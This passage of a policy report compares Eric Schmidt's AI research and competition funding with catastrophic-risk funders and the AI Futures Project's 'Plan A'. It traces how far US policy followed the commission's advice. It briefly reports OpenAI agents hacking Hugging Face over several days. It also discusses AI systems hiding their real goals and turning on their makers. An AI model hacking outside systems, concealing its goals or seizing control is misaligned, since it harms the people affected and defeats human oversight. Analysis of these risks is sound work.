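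### Is there a China condition?

Neither of the 2026 safety calls required applicants to show that their work would help the United States compete, and Schmidt Sciences encouraged collaboration across borders. In principle, a Chinese university could have applied. Individual grant agreements may contain further terms, and it is unclear whether any grant has gone to a researcher in China.

By 2025 AI2050 had 99 fellows in eight countries, according to the Kempner Institute. At least seven of the 28 fellows for 2026, a quarter, work outside the United States. Six of them belong to ELLIS and come from four European countries. The seventh, Chris Maddison, works on the shortage of data in drug discovery at a Canadian university, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*. If every fellow received the same amount,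 these seven would get about $4 million of the $16 million.

The foreign share of all Schmidt's AI research funding is harder to work out. Granted AI calculates that Massachusetts, California and New York account for 53% of the Schmidt Fund's grants. The Fund also supports organisations in 30 other states, so if the calculation includes grants abroad, the foreign share must be well under half. But the 53% figure is based on all the Fund's grants, not just those for AI.

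### How does the research fit the policy work?

The research and the competition agenda conflict most clearly over openness. AI2050 wants its fellows' work to be open-source and published, so engineers in Beijing can use it as easily as those in California. Feldman, in the impact report, hopes that discovery will remain "a global public good". By contrast, SCSP asked for strict export controls on AI source code and training data in its January 2025 memo.

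The two are easier to reconcile if SCSP only wanted to restrict the most dangerous systems. Most academic research has little to do with such systems, and the NSCAI itself argued that a strong university system helps the United States compete. Most of the fellows are at American universities, so the United States still benefits more than other countries from their training and contacts.

The eighth hard problem is closer to Schmidt's policy interests, but Manyika framed it differently from the NSCAI. His examples include avoiding races "at the expense of safety", governing autonomous weapons and writing AI treaties that each side can verify. He doesn't mention China or call for an American lead in the text.

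The research on verification could matter most to policy. Schmidt's main doubt about an AI agreement with China is that either side might cheat in secret. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Institute Fellow in Residence*, a job advertisement for recent PhD graduates, lists "hardware-enabled verification of AI agreements" among four research areas. The idea is that features built into chips or data centres could show how the hardware was being used, so each government could check the other without having to trust it. If this worked, it would reduce Schmidt's doubt about an agreement.

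But the effort appears to be small. Schmidt Sciences planned to hire at most four of these fellows across all four research areas in 2026. They were to stay for 12 to 18 months and spend part of their time helping with its other work. Grants to outside researchers may add to the verification work, but the 2026 safety calls don't make it a priority.

### Could the funder influence the results?

A funder can influence research by choosing which questions get money, even if it never asks a scientist to change a conclusion. Both safety calls concentrate on technical problems. AI2050 has also supported economists, political scientists and philosophers, so it could in principle fund someone who thinks the contest with China is a mistake. Because nominations are closed, outsiders cannot tell whether such people have been considered.

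Grantees have some reasons to be careful. Fellows may hope for extra money or another grant, and one of the programme's two chairs is a senior executive at Google, whose products many fellows study. Schmidt Sciences' staff also do research with academics, so the funder is less of an outsider. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences listed an article by Hale Sirin, one of its employees, and two university researchers on AI agents that develop their own languages.

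On the other hand, professors usually have salaries and other funders, so they depend much less on Schmidt than the FAS fellows did. Outside reviewers helped judge the trustworthy AI proposals, and applicants had to explain what people would learn if their project failed. That makes it easier to report a disappointing result.

Schmidt's companies could benefit from some of this work. Better control of robots, for example, might help a drone maker like Perennial Autonomy. Open publication limits the advantage, because Perennial's competitors can read the same papers.

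### How large are these sums?

At $25 million a year, the original commitment to AI2050 equals about 8% of the $316 million that the Schmidt Fund disbursed in 2024. If the 2025 awards last two or three years, the three newest cohorts together cost somewhat less, $17 million to $20 million a year, or about 6%. The $10 million for AI safety in 2025 would be 3% of that total even if Schmidt Sciences paid it all in one year.

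Other subjects get similar or larger amounts. In August 2026 Schmidt Sciences announced $26 million for turning climate models into practical advice, and in October it gave $10 million to a programme on AI and the humanities. Michael Belinsky, who leads its safety programme, said in 2025 that philanthropy, companies and governments all underfund the science of AI safety. Judging by the amounts announced that year, Schmidt Sciences was underfunding it too, although the 2026 call allows much larger grants.

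AI2050 may cost about as much as SCSP. Schmidt probably spends more on AI research than on SCSP if you also count the postdoctoral programme and the safety grants.

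## How does this agenda differ from that of catastrophic-risk funders?

Schmidt's grants for AI safety are small compared with those of donors who treat catastrophe as the main problem. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

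Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, more than the Schmidt Fund paid out across all subjects in the whole of 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so the gap in yearly spending is smaller than these totals suggest. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That grant is larger than the Schmidts' five-year commitment to AI2050.

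It is unclear how much Coefficient Giving spends on policy, and its published totals may omit that spending. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on policy, law and international coordination. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. He co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and technological progress.

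Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at 86%. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads, both campaigns and makes grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes one of the smaller funders, which gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

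### The two agendas compared

| | Competition agenda | Catastrophic-risk funders |
|---|---|---|
| Danger feared | China gains military and economic superiority | People lose control of AI, or someone uses it to kill on a huge scale |
| Whose safety counts | Americans and their allies | Everyone, including people in China |
| Speed | Faster | Slower at the frontier, though funders and grantees disagree |
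| China | A rival to outpace | A rival whose cooperation may be necessary |
| Rules for AI companies | Protection against theft; otherwise light | Testing, disclosure and sometimes limits on research |
| Staff and institutions | Former officials, defence experts, fellows in many agencies | Research labs, forecasters, AI policy fellows |

Both sides think AI is dangerous, but they expect the danger from different places. Coefficient's governance call, in a copy on Longterm Wiki, lists the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among the risks it wants to reduce. SCSP's AGI memo dealt with attacks by hostile countries and had no plan for an American system that its developers couldn't control. In its 2024 strategy, *Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP did recommend spending on misalignment and misuse, but it also argued that, given the rivalry with other countries,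 people should not talk about AGI mainly in terms of risk.

If an American university publishes a method that makes AI systems more reliable and a Chinese laboratory adopts it, a funder who worries about human extinction would welcome that. A funder who wants the United States to stay ahead would have mixed feelings, because a more reliable Chinese model is also a better competitor. Schmidt funds both approaches, the first through his safety grants and the second through SCSP.

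Catastrophic-risk funders are less united on how fast AI should advance than their critics suppose. Some of the groups they support want a long international delay, but Coefficient doesn't call for one in its announcement. It argues that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years and that the world isn't ready, and it is responding by making grants faster. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for the project.

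China's place in the safety agenda has changed as governments have taken up the subject. By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare the next month, Salib (2026) argued that Beijing won't accept an agreement to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. This approach uses pressure, as the competition agenda does, but for a purpose many safety advocates share.

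The rules they want for AI companies also overlap only partly. SCSP asked for compulsory cybersecurity standards, but Schmidt warned against "premature regulation" in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants to regulate AI research itself. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he suggested requiring companies to spend at most 20% of their computing power on research and development and the rest on serving customers. Companies could keep selling their current models freely but would improve them more slowly.

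SCSP aims to get the government to buy, build and restrict things, so it hires people who know the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Coefficient puts much more into research organisations. It recently recommended over $70 million for two years of work at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

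### Crash programmes or a decade of delay?

The disagreement is clearest between SCSP's call for several parallel AGI programmes and the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo's team had become known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it. The sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), announced on 9 July 2026, sets out what the team thinks governments should do instead. They call it Plan A and stress that it is a recommendation, not a forecast.

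In outline, it works like this:

1. **A deal in 2029.** The United States and China agree not to let AI systems improve themselves at runaway speed. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in making chips join later. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others can check.
2. **A count of the chips.** The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect.
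3. **Open research.** Companies publish how they train their models and what they are working on. They keep only the model weights secret, along with customers' conversations.
4. **A rising ceiling.** From the early 2030s both countries let their companies build more capable systems, at the same pace. They pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts.
5. **Alignment, then superintelligence.** Under heavy guard, large numbers of these expert-level systems work on how to make a superintelligence safe. In the scenario they succeed by about 2040, but the pause can continue if they don't.

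The plan also has a penalty for breaking the deal. Computing power will have grown a great deal by the mid-2030s, so a race that restarted then would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The two sides therefore agree that the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Like the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, it relies on data centres being easy to damage. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to sabotage each other without permission, whereas the AI Futures Project wants them to agree in advance on what to destroy and when.

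This is an unusual slowdown. The plan delays the step from expert-level AI to something far beyond it, but in the scenario the American economy still grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

#### Which premises lead to opposite advice?

SCSP and the AI Futures Project reach different conclusions, but both expect very powerful AI soon and think that whoever controls it will have enormous power. SCSP thought the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to build systems smarter than people in one to ten years. Both plans depend on these beliefs, so someone who considers AI an ordinary technology has no reason to accept either.

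The two agendas differ on what happens to the country that wins the race to AGI. SCSP described a choice between moonshots and gradually "ceding leadership to China", and promised a century of dominance if the United States chose well. Its argument assumes that a country that builds AGI will be able to direct it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and others, expects people to lose effective control as the systems become superintelligent. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that under current conditions AI systems were more likely than not to turn on their makers. If he is right, the country that builds AGI first would not benefit from winning.

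Kokotajlo's estimate is much harder to support than the weaker claim that developers don't yet have reliable control. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. This is good evidence for the weaker claim, but it doesn't show that a future system would probably try to take over. Kokotajlo argues that a capable system could hide its real goals until nobody could stop it, so developers can't learn from ordinary failures. This is possible, but an argument about failures that nobody can observe is hard to confirm or refute.

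The AI Futures Project has a separate objection that holds even if developers learn to control superintelligent AI. For some months, a handful of people, perhaps one, would command the world's only superintelligent systems, and some of their options would amount to seizing power. Kokotajlo thinks the United States might stop being a democracy. He argues that a superintelligence would help a president in any struggle, including a domestic political one, where a nuclear arsenal is of little use. The military AGI cluster that SCSP proposed would make this danger worse. SCSP worried about which country would have the power and paid little attention to who would hold it within the United States.

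They also disagree about whether a lead improves safety. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues don't expect the winner to have much of a lead, which fits Schmidt's estimate of six months. They also don't expect the winner to slow down unilaterally, and Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be nearly enough to solve alignment.

None of this leads to Plan A unless China would sign a deal and inspectors could enforce it. The two questions, about control and about China, give four combinations:

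| | China would agree, and inspectors could check | China would refuse or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The winner could control its AI | A deal is possible, but the leader gives up an advantage | Race to win, as SCSP advised |
| The winner would probably lose control | Delay by agreement, as in Plan A | Threaten sabotage, or slow down alone |

*Superintelligence Strategy* fits best in the bottom right of the table, which helps explain why Schmidt could sign it and still doubt that an agreement would last. So a person can fully share the worry about losing control and still reject Plan A because they don't trust Beijing.

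#### Would China agree, and could anyone check?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, argues that China would consent to the deal. Chinese leaders have similar fears about social disruption and disaster, and they are currently behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. This is plausible and fits Salib's view of what China would accept. But the deal appeals to China because the United States gives up its lead, which makes Washington's consent harder to get. The team deals with this problem by assuming that American leaders choose wisely.

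The plan for checking compliance is more developed. Only a few companies design AI chips, and few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help find the rest. The team estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them. If China hid the remaining 1.5%, the team calculates that its secret project would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI improvement. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop and would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

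That last calculation depends on how quickly software improves. If better methods sharply reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs, a small hidden stock becomes a threat much sooner, so Alexander accepts that the plan has a time limit. He also expects the agreement to decay. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

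The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it did. In July he expected AI to take over AI research by the end of 2028, but on 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. If that is right, Plan A's 2029 deal would come too late. This may be why the project's later proposals are smaller. In November it published one for verified disclosure of how companies divide their computing power, and another for pacing AI by moving that power to other uses.

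#### Who pays for the AI Futures Project?

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor it doesn't name. Tallinn's fund recommended $2,035,000 for it in 2025, including $500,000 that depended on matching gifts. In September 2025 the group reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project*. The $1.44 million equals the recommendation minus the matching money and the $95,000 the group had already received.

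These sums are modest. Five of SCSP's staff together earned nearly as much in 2022 as Tallinn's fund recommended for the whole AI Futures Project in 2025. The AI Futures Project doesn't list Coefficient among its main funders, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, is chief scientist at Redwood, which Coefficient supports. That doesn't mean Coefficient endorses Plan A. Anyone who wants Schmidt to be more open about his giving could also fairly object to the AI Futures Project's anonymous donor.

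### Where the lines blur

The best example of overlap predates SCSP. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services and also served on the 15-member NSCAI under Schmidt. He later became head of RAND. CSET's researchers published early studies of how the United States and its allies could limit China's access to chipmaking machines, and the NSCAI recommended such controls in 2021. Open Philanthropy, the leading safety donor, therefore paid for some of the research behind the competition agenda's best-known policy.

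Tallinn's fund also supports institutions that Washington associates with national security or technological competition. In 2025 it recommended just over $1 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. It also recommended a total of about $1.06 million for Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and its advocacy arm. Hendrycks is therefore both a grantee of a catastrophic-risk funder and Schmidt's co-author. When their paper came out, The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025) said that the warning had not come from the usual doomsayers. That was true of Schmidt and Wang, but Hendrycks had been warning about extinction for years.

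The two kinds of funder pool some of their money. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also contributed. Cooperation is easy here because the fund pays for technical work that serves both agendas. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability in a model is useful to funders worried about China and to those worried about extinction.

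The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has worked with both camps. Schmidt Futures helped fund its government fellows. In September 2025, FAS and the Future of Life Institute held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol, and the institute paid for the event and the report that followed. According to FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the roughly 80 participants included officials, academics and people from industry. They warned against treating the rivalry with China as a simple race to AGI and were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", which was SCSP's main idea.

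There is little evidence that FAS follows its funders. The views in the report came largely from the participants, though the Future of Life Institute helped to organise the event. The policy options are also moderate, and SCSP could accept most of them. FAS suggested a government hub for AI risk modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, independent testing of advanced systems and closer work with allies in the chip supply chain.

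#### The same tools for different reasons

Export controls have had supporters in both camps. Backers of the competition agenda want to hold China back, while people worried about catastrophe see that controls can keep the most powerful chips in fewer places and make them easier to track. Support on the safety side has become more conditional, though. Kokotajlo's list of useful measures includes "enforcing or repealing" export controls, which suggests that he dislikes the present half-enforced system more than he favours either outcome. Plan A would eventually replace the controls with a chip supply that Washington and Beijing supervise together.

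Both camps also want to protect model weights from theft, but they disagree about whether companies should keep almost everything else secret. SCSP wanted to keep source code and training data from rivals. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights", Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders can check the companies' work and see what goals they are giving their systems. A reader of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum objected that full openness is close to the opposite of good security, and that a country can't take back research it has published. That seems right, and it makes openness hard to reconcile with the team's aim of keeping progress reversible. The team would answer that its plan includes letting others catch up.

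Both camps also want technical staff in government. Like the NSCAI, Kokotajlo wants the government to build its own knowledge of AI. Open Philanthropy has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI policy fellows in agencies and congressional offices.

Politico investigated both sets of fellows. Its 2022 reports on Schmidt concentrated on his investments and on the objections of ethics lawyers inside OSTP. Its October 2023 report on Horizon covered the funder's ties to leading AI companies but was more about ideas. It cited critics who feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. Congress seems to have paid more formal attention to Schmidt's fellows, since Grassley wrote to ten federal offices about FAS placements and no similar set of letters about Horizon has come to light. One reason may be that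 some Horizon fellows were working for members of Congress. In December 2023 the House Science Committee's leaders, including Frank Lucas, questioned a federal standards agency's plans to fund outside AI safety research, but that dispute was about grants, not fellows.

A few people hold both views. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, described both the familiar race with China for economic and military supremacy and a race towards superintelligence, which he called "alien to our strategic thinking". His description is reasonable, but it leaves open what a government should do when winning the first race means speeding up the second.

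### What each side holds against the other

Supporters of competition most often argue that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. The AI Futures Project has two replies. Plan A would bind both countries, so neither would slow down alone. Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He thinks Chinese progress would slow down too, because it depends largely on American progress.

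The second reply is weaker than the first. If Chinese laboratories mostly copy American work, they could keep advancing for about six months before they ran out of work to copy. By then they would have caught up, and nothing would stop them from spending more on original research. Domestic rules could still make sense as an opening offer, but whoever proposes them should admit that the United States might lose its lead as a result, and argue that the lead matters less than people think.

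Other critics find Plan A unrealistic. Reed Albergotti of Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed, though he liked its optimism about growth. The newsletter Faster, Please! dismissed the whole scenario because it considered one key premise "plainly absurd". Kokotajlo replies that he was trying to analyse the problem carefully, not to persuade, and that it is worth recommending what would be good even if officials probably won't listen. That is a fair answer, since his team published such low odds. The plan's ending will not help it in Washington, however. According to Alexander, governments would give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons by around 2040, once they were very sure the systems were aligned.

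The catastrophic-risk side mainly objects that racing is reckless. Tegmark (2024) wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that "an AGI race is a suicide race." He was responding to the US-China commission's proposal, not to SCSP's, which came two months later. Defenders of competition reply that China will build the technology anyway, and that a democracy should have it first. That argument is strong if developers can control what they build but very weak if they can't, so it doesn't answer Tegmark. Schmidt comes closer in his later paper by accepting that a bid for superintelligence could end in disaster and looking for a way to deter one without trusting China.

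Each camp can also accuse the other's donors of self-interest. Schmidt owns a drone company and many AI investments. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. The safety field may soon depend more heavily on AI fortunes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies would then rely on donors whose wealth depends on the value of those companies.

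Safety donors can reply that a ten-year delay would probably reduce the value of their shares, much as Schmidt's defenders can point out that export controls hurt some of his. This defence is stronger for Plan A than for milder regulation. Testing and disclosure rules cost a large company relatively little and may keep out smaller rivals, so an investor in Anthropic could support them and still gain financially. Redwood's part in investigating OpenAI's agents is a good sign that safety donors' money can fund critical investigations, though an equally critical investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test.

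## Has the money changed American policy?

Schmidt's money has probably changed American policy a little, though less than a list of adopted proposals suggests. Congress paid for the NSCAI, so the commission's successes are evidence of his influence as a government adviser, not of the effects of his giving. His money matters mainly from October 2021, when SCSP took over from the commission. By then Congress had enacted some of the commission's early recommendations, and the biggest measures that followed had other powerful backers.

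| Proposal | What followed | How close? | Who else wanted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civil AI research by 2026 (NSCAI, 2021) | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | Far short | Universities, other think tanks |
| A national AI research resource (NSCAI, 2020) | Task force in the defence act for fiscal 2021; pilot from 2024 | Same name and first step, much less money | Stanford and other universities |
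| Chip factory subsidies and a 40% tax credit (NSCAI, 2021) | CHIPS and Science Act, 2022, with a 25% credit | Close | Chip companies, senators of both parties |
| Denying China advanced chipmaking machines (NSCAI, 2021) | October 2022 controls; Dutch and Japanese rules in 2023 | Close | CSET, the first Trump administration |
| Certificates and reports for AI chip sales to China (NSCAI, 2021) | October 2022 ban on the best AI chips | The ban went much further | Chip companies also opposed broad bans |
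| A White House technology council under the vice president (NSCAI, 2021) | A smaller AI office already existed; no such council | Not adopted | Supporters of a national technology strategy |
| Several crash programmes for AGI (SCSP, January 2025) | No national AGI programme | Not adopted | The US-China commission |

### Research money and shared computing

The research budget is the clearest failure. Under the commission's plan for annual doubling, civil AI research spending should have risen from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, the baseline in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), to $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government invested roughly $3.3 billion that year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about a fifth of the target but more than three times the 2020 figure. At the same growth rate, around 27% a year,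 spending would reach $32 billion in about 2035, nine years after the plan's 2026 target.

The commission also wanted a National Technology Foundation with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, but Congress never created it. Instead, the CHIPS and Science Act set up a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation (NSF), an arrangement closer to the one in a bill that Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had introduced in May 2020. The act also authorised more money for science agencies, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. A commentary on The Republic of Agora (2024) complained that Congress was failing to do so, as it had after a similar act in 2007.

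Federal policy has since moved both towards and away from the commission's advice. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut. In July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The commission would presumably have welcomed that. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also released a report urging the government to direct research money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than to universities, which the commission had wanted federal money to strengthen.

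The best evidence of the commission's influence is the national AI research resource, a plan to give researchers outside large companies access to computing power and data. In early 2020 the commission recommended a task force and a pilot under that name, and Congress ordered the task force in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. This annual law sets military policy, and members attach many other measures to it because it nearly always passes. Stanford was campaigning for a similar "national research cloud" at the time, so the idea wasn't the commission's alone, but Congress's measure matches the commission's recommendations unusually closely in name, method and timing.

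Results have been more modest. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with much less money.

### Chip factories

Congress had already created the chip subsidy programme when the commission published its final report. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the commission asked Congress to fund new programmes that the latest defence act had authorised. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner had also put a 40% tax credit in a bill in June 2020, before the commission recommended one, so the commission may well have taken the number from Congress.

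Chip companies wanted the subsidies, and pandemic shortages gave carmakers and other customers a reason to support them. Scissors (2025) argues in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* that Chinese economic conduct was the main force behind the wider American turn to industrial policy. Schmidt campaigned for the act, but with this much support it would probably have passed without him. Congress set the credit at 25% and raised it to 35% in 2025, closer to the commission's figure.

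Passing the law also didn't settle how the government would carry it out. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel. The company received roughly $5.7 billion of its chip funding in exchange for more than 274 million shares, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*. NSCAI had asked for grants and tax credits, and wrote in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that it did not want "a state-directed economy". GAO also found that the Commerce Department still needed a plan to re-establish a lapsed industry advisory committee, a minor requirement of the defence act for fiscal 2021.

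### Did the commission design the October 2022 export controls?

The money has changed American policy only in part. On chipmaking machines, policy closely followed the commission's advice. The export-control chapter of NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to generally refuse export licenses to China for two kinds of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. The United States restricted advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the other two countries introduced their own controls in 2023. However, Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that Chinese buyers had been unable to get the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet machines, since 2019, so on those machines the commission was endorsing an existing policy.

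On AI chips, the government did not follow the commission's proposal. The commission warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could badly damage American chipmakers. It proposed letting companies sell high-end AI chips to China if they certified that buyers wouldn't use them for human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance, and reported their sales every quarter. The October 2022 rules instead stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips there. Allen (2023) describes the rules as a break with nearly three decades of policy because they no longer depended on the buyer or the intended use. The commission's proposal had followed the older approach.

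Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, explained the change of thinking on 16 September 2022 in a speech at SCSP's technology summit. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. Schmidt's commission had set a target of two generations, so the policy Sullivan described went beyond its recommendation, which makes it harder to credit SCSP with the change. The speech is good evidence that SCSP could attract the officials who made policy. SCSP's staff may have changed their minds by then, or even encouraged the change in private, but the speech doesn't show that.

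The commission and the Biden administration did share a broader aim. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* says export controls should not only keep sensitive products from rivals but also slow their efforts to build their own industries. Schmidt can therefore fairly claim to have argued for the strategy, but not to have designed its best-known measure.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. That weakened the 2022 policy, but supervised sales are closer to the commission's 2021 proposal than a ban is. The comparison is limited because the commission wrote before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington expected chips to matter so much. By January 2025, SCSP was asking for strict controls on chip designs.

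### Offices and crash programmes

The commission's plans for new institutions mostly failed or came out smaller. The defence act for fiscal 2021 had created an office inside OSTP to coordinate AI research, but the commission wanted a much stronger body, a council under the vice president with a senior presidential aide running it day to day. In *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (January 2023), SCSP was still looking for "an organizational home" for technology strategy. Two years later, its AGI memo again proposed a White House team under the vice president.

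The commission had also proposed a government academy for technologists. Congress set up a Defense Department Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which despite its name is a scholarship programme. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, credits itself and a caucus of veterans with helping to pass it. They may deserve the credit, since a recommendation becomes law only if members of Congress take it up.

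The United States has not carried out SCSP's most ambitious proposal, a large national AGI programme. AI Today (2025), a magazine devoted to SCSP's work, acknowledged that no such programme existed yet. The Genesis Mission comes closest, but its purpose is to apply AI to science. Even if the government did start an AGI programme, SCSP couldn't claim sole credit, because the US-China commission called for one first, as listed in USCC's *Recommendations*.

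### How many recommendations did the government adopt?

The figure people usually cite comes from the commission itself, which said that more than 19 of its recommendations were in the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to Executive Gov, a government news site. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, who later joined SCSP, told the AI newsletter The Batch that the number was 19 (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021).

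That is an impressive number for a single act, but it can't be turned into a success rate. With Honor counts 45 recommendations in the final report, which came out two months after the act became law. The 19 must have come from earlier reports, so dividing 19 by 45 would be meaningless. The count also gives equal weight to small and large measures. One of Rigler's examples was testing military recruits' computational thinking, a much smaller measure than doubling a research budget.

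Another of her claims, that the State Department formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns, gives the commission too much credit. The department had told Congress in June 2019, a month before the commission's first report, that it planned such a bureau. The commission may have helped revive a stalled plan, but it didn't originate it.

Other commissions offer a rough standard. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions and found that the most successful kind got about half of their recommendations implemented, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. These commissions had a narrow task, and the executive branch had set them up after a crisis. The NSCAI had a broad task, and Congress created it without a crisis, so it probably had a harder job. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body for cybersecurity,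 listed 82 recommendations in March 2020. Four years later the government had fully implemented 30.5% of them, about 25, according to *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report* (Edwards, 2024). Grading each NSCAI recommendation in a similar way would be much more useful than the count of 19.

### Why adoption doesn't prove influence

Congress created the commission because it already cared about AI. The same 2018 act directed the Pentagon to "develop, mature, and transition" AI into operational use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Bajraktari recalls in AI Today that when the commission needed to borrow staff from federal agencies, approvals that normally took months came almost immediately. He tells the story to show how urgent the work was, but it also shows that officials didn't need much persuading.

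Both parties had also turned against China, and other groups were writing similar programmes. In September 2020 a bipartisan group on the House Armed Services Committee made 14 recommendations for competing with China and Russia, with 55 more detailed ones beneath them. The Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) later tracked what became of them. In January 2021 the think tank CNAS (2021) called for federal research spending of at least 2% of GDP by 2030, twice the NSCAI's target. When Congress does something that several groups asked for, each of them can claim a success.

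These groups aren't entirely independent of Schmidt, though. He sat on a task force at the Council on Foreign Relations (2019) with Eric Lander, later head of OSTP, and James Manyika, who now co-chairs AI2050 with Schmidt. That task force also wanted the government to restore research funding. Treating its position as independent of him would understate Schmidt's influence, because he may have helped create some of the agreement that now makes his role hard to isolate.

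Ideas also moved from Congress to the commission. In its final report, the NSCAI says it worked closely with members of Congress and their staff. A congressional aide could suggest an idea to the commission, then put it into a bill once the commission had endorsed it. The endorsement might help the bill pass even though the idea had come from Congress.

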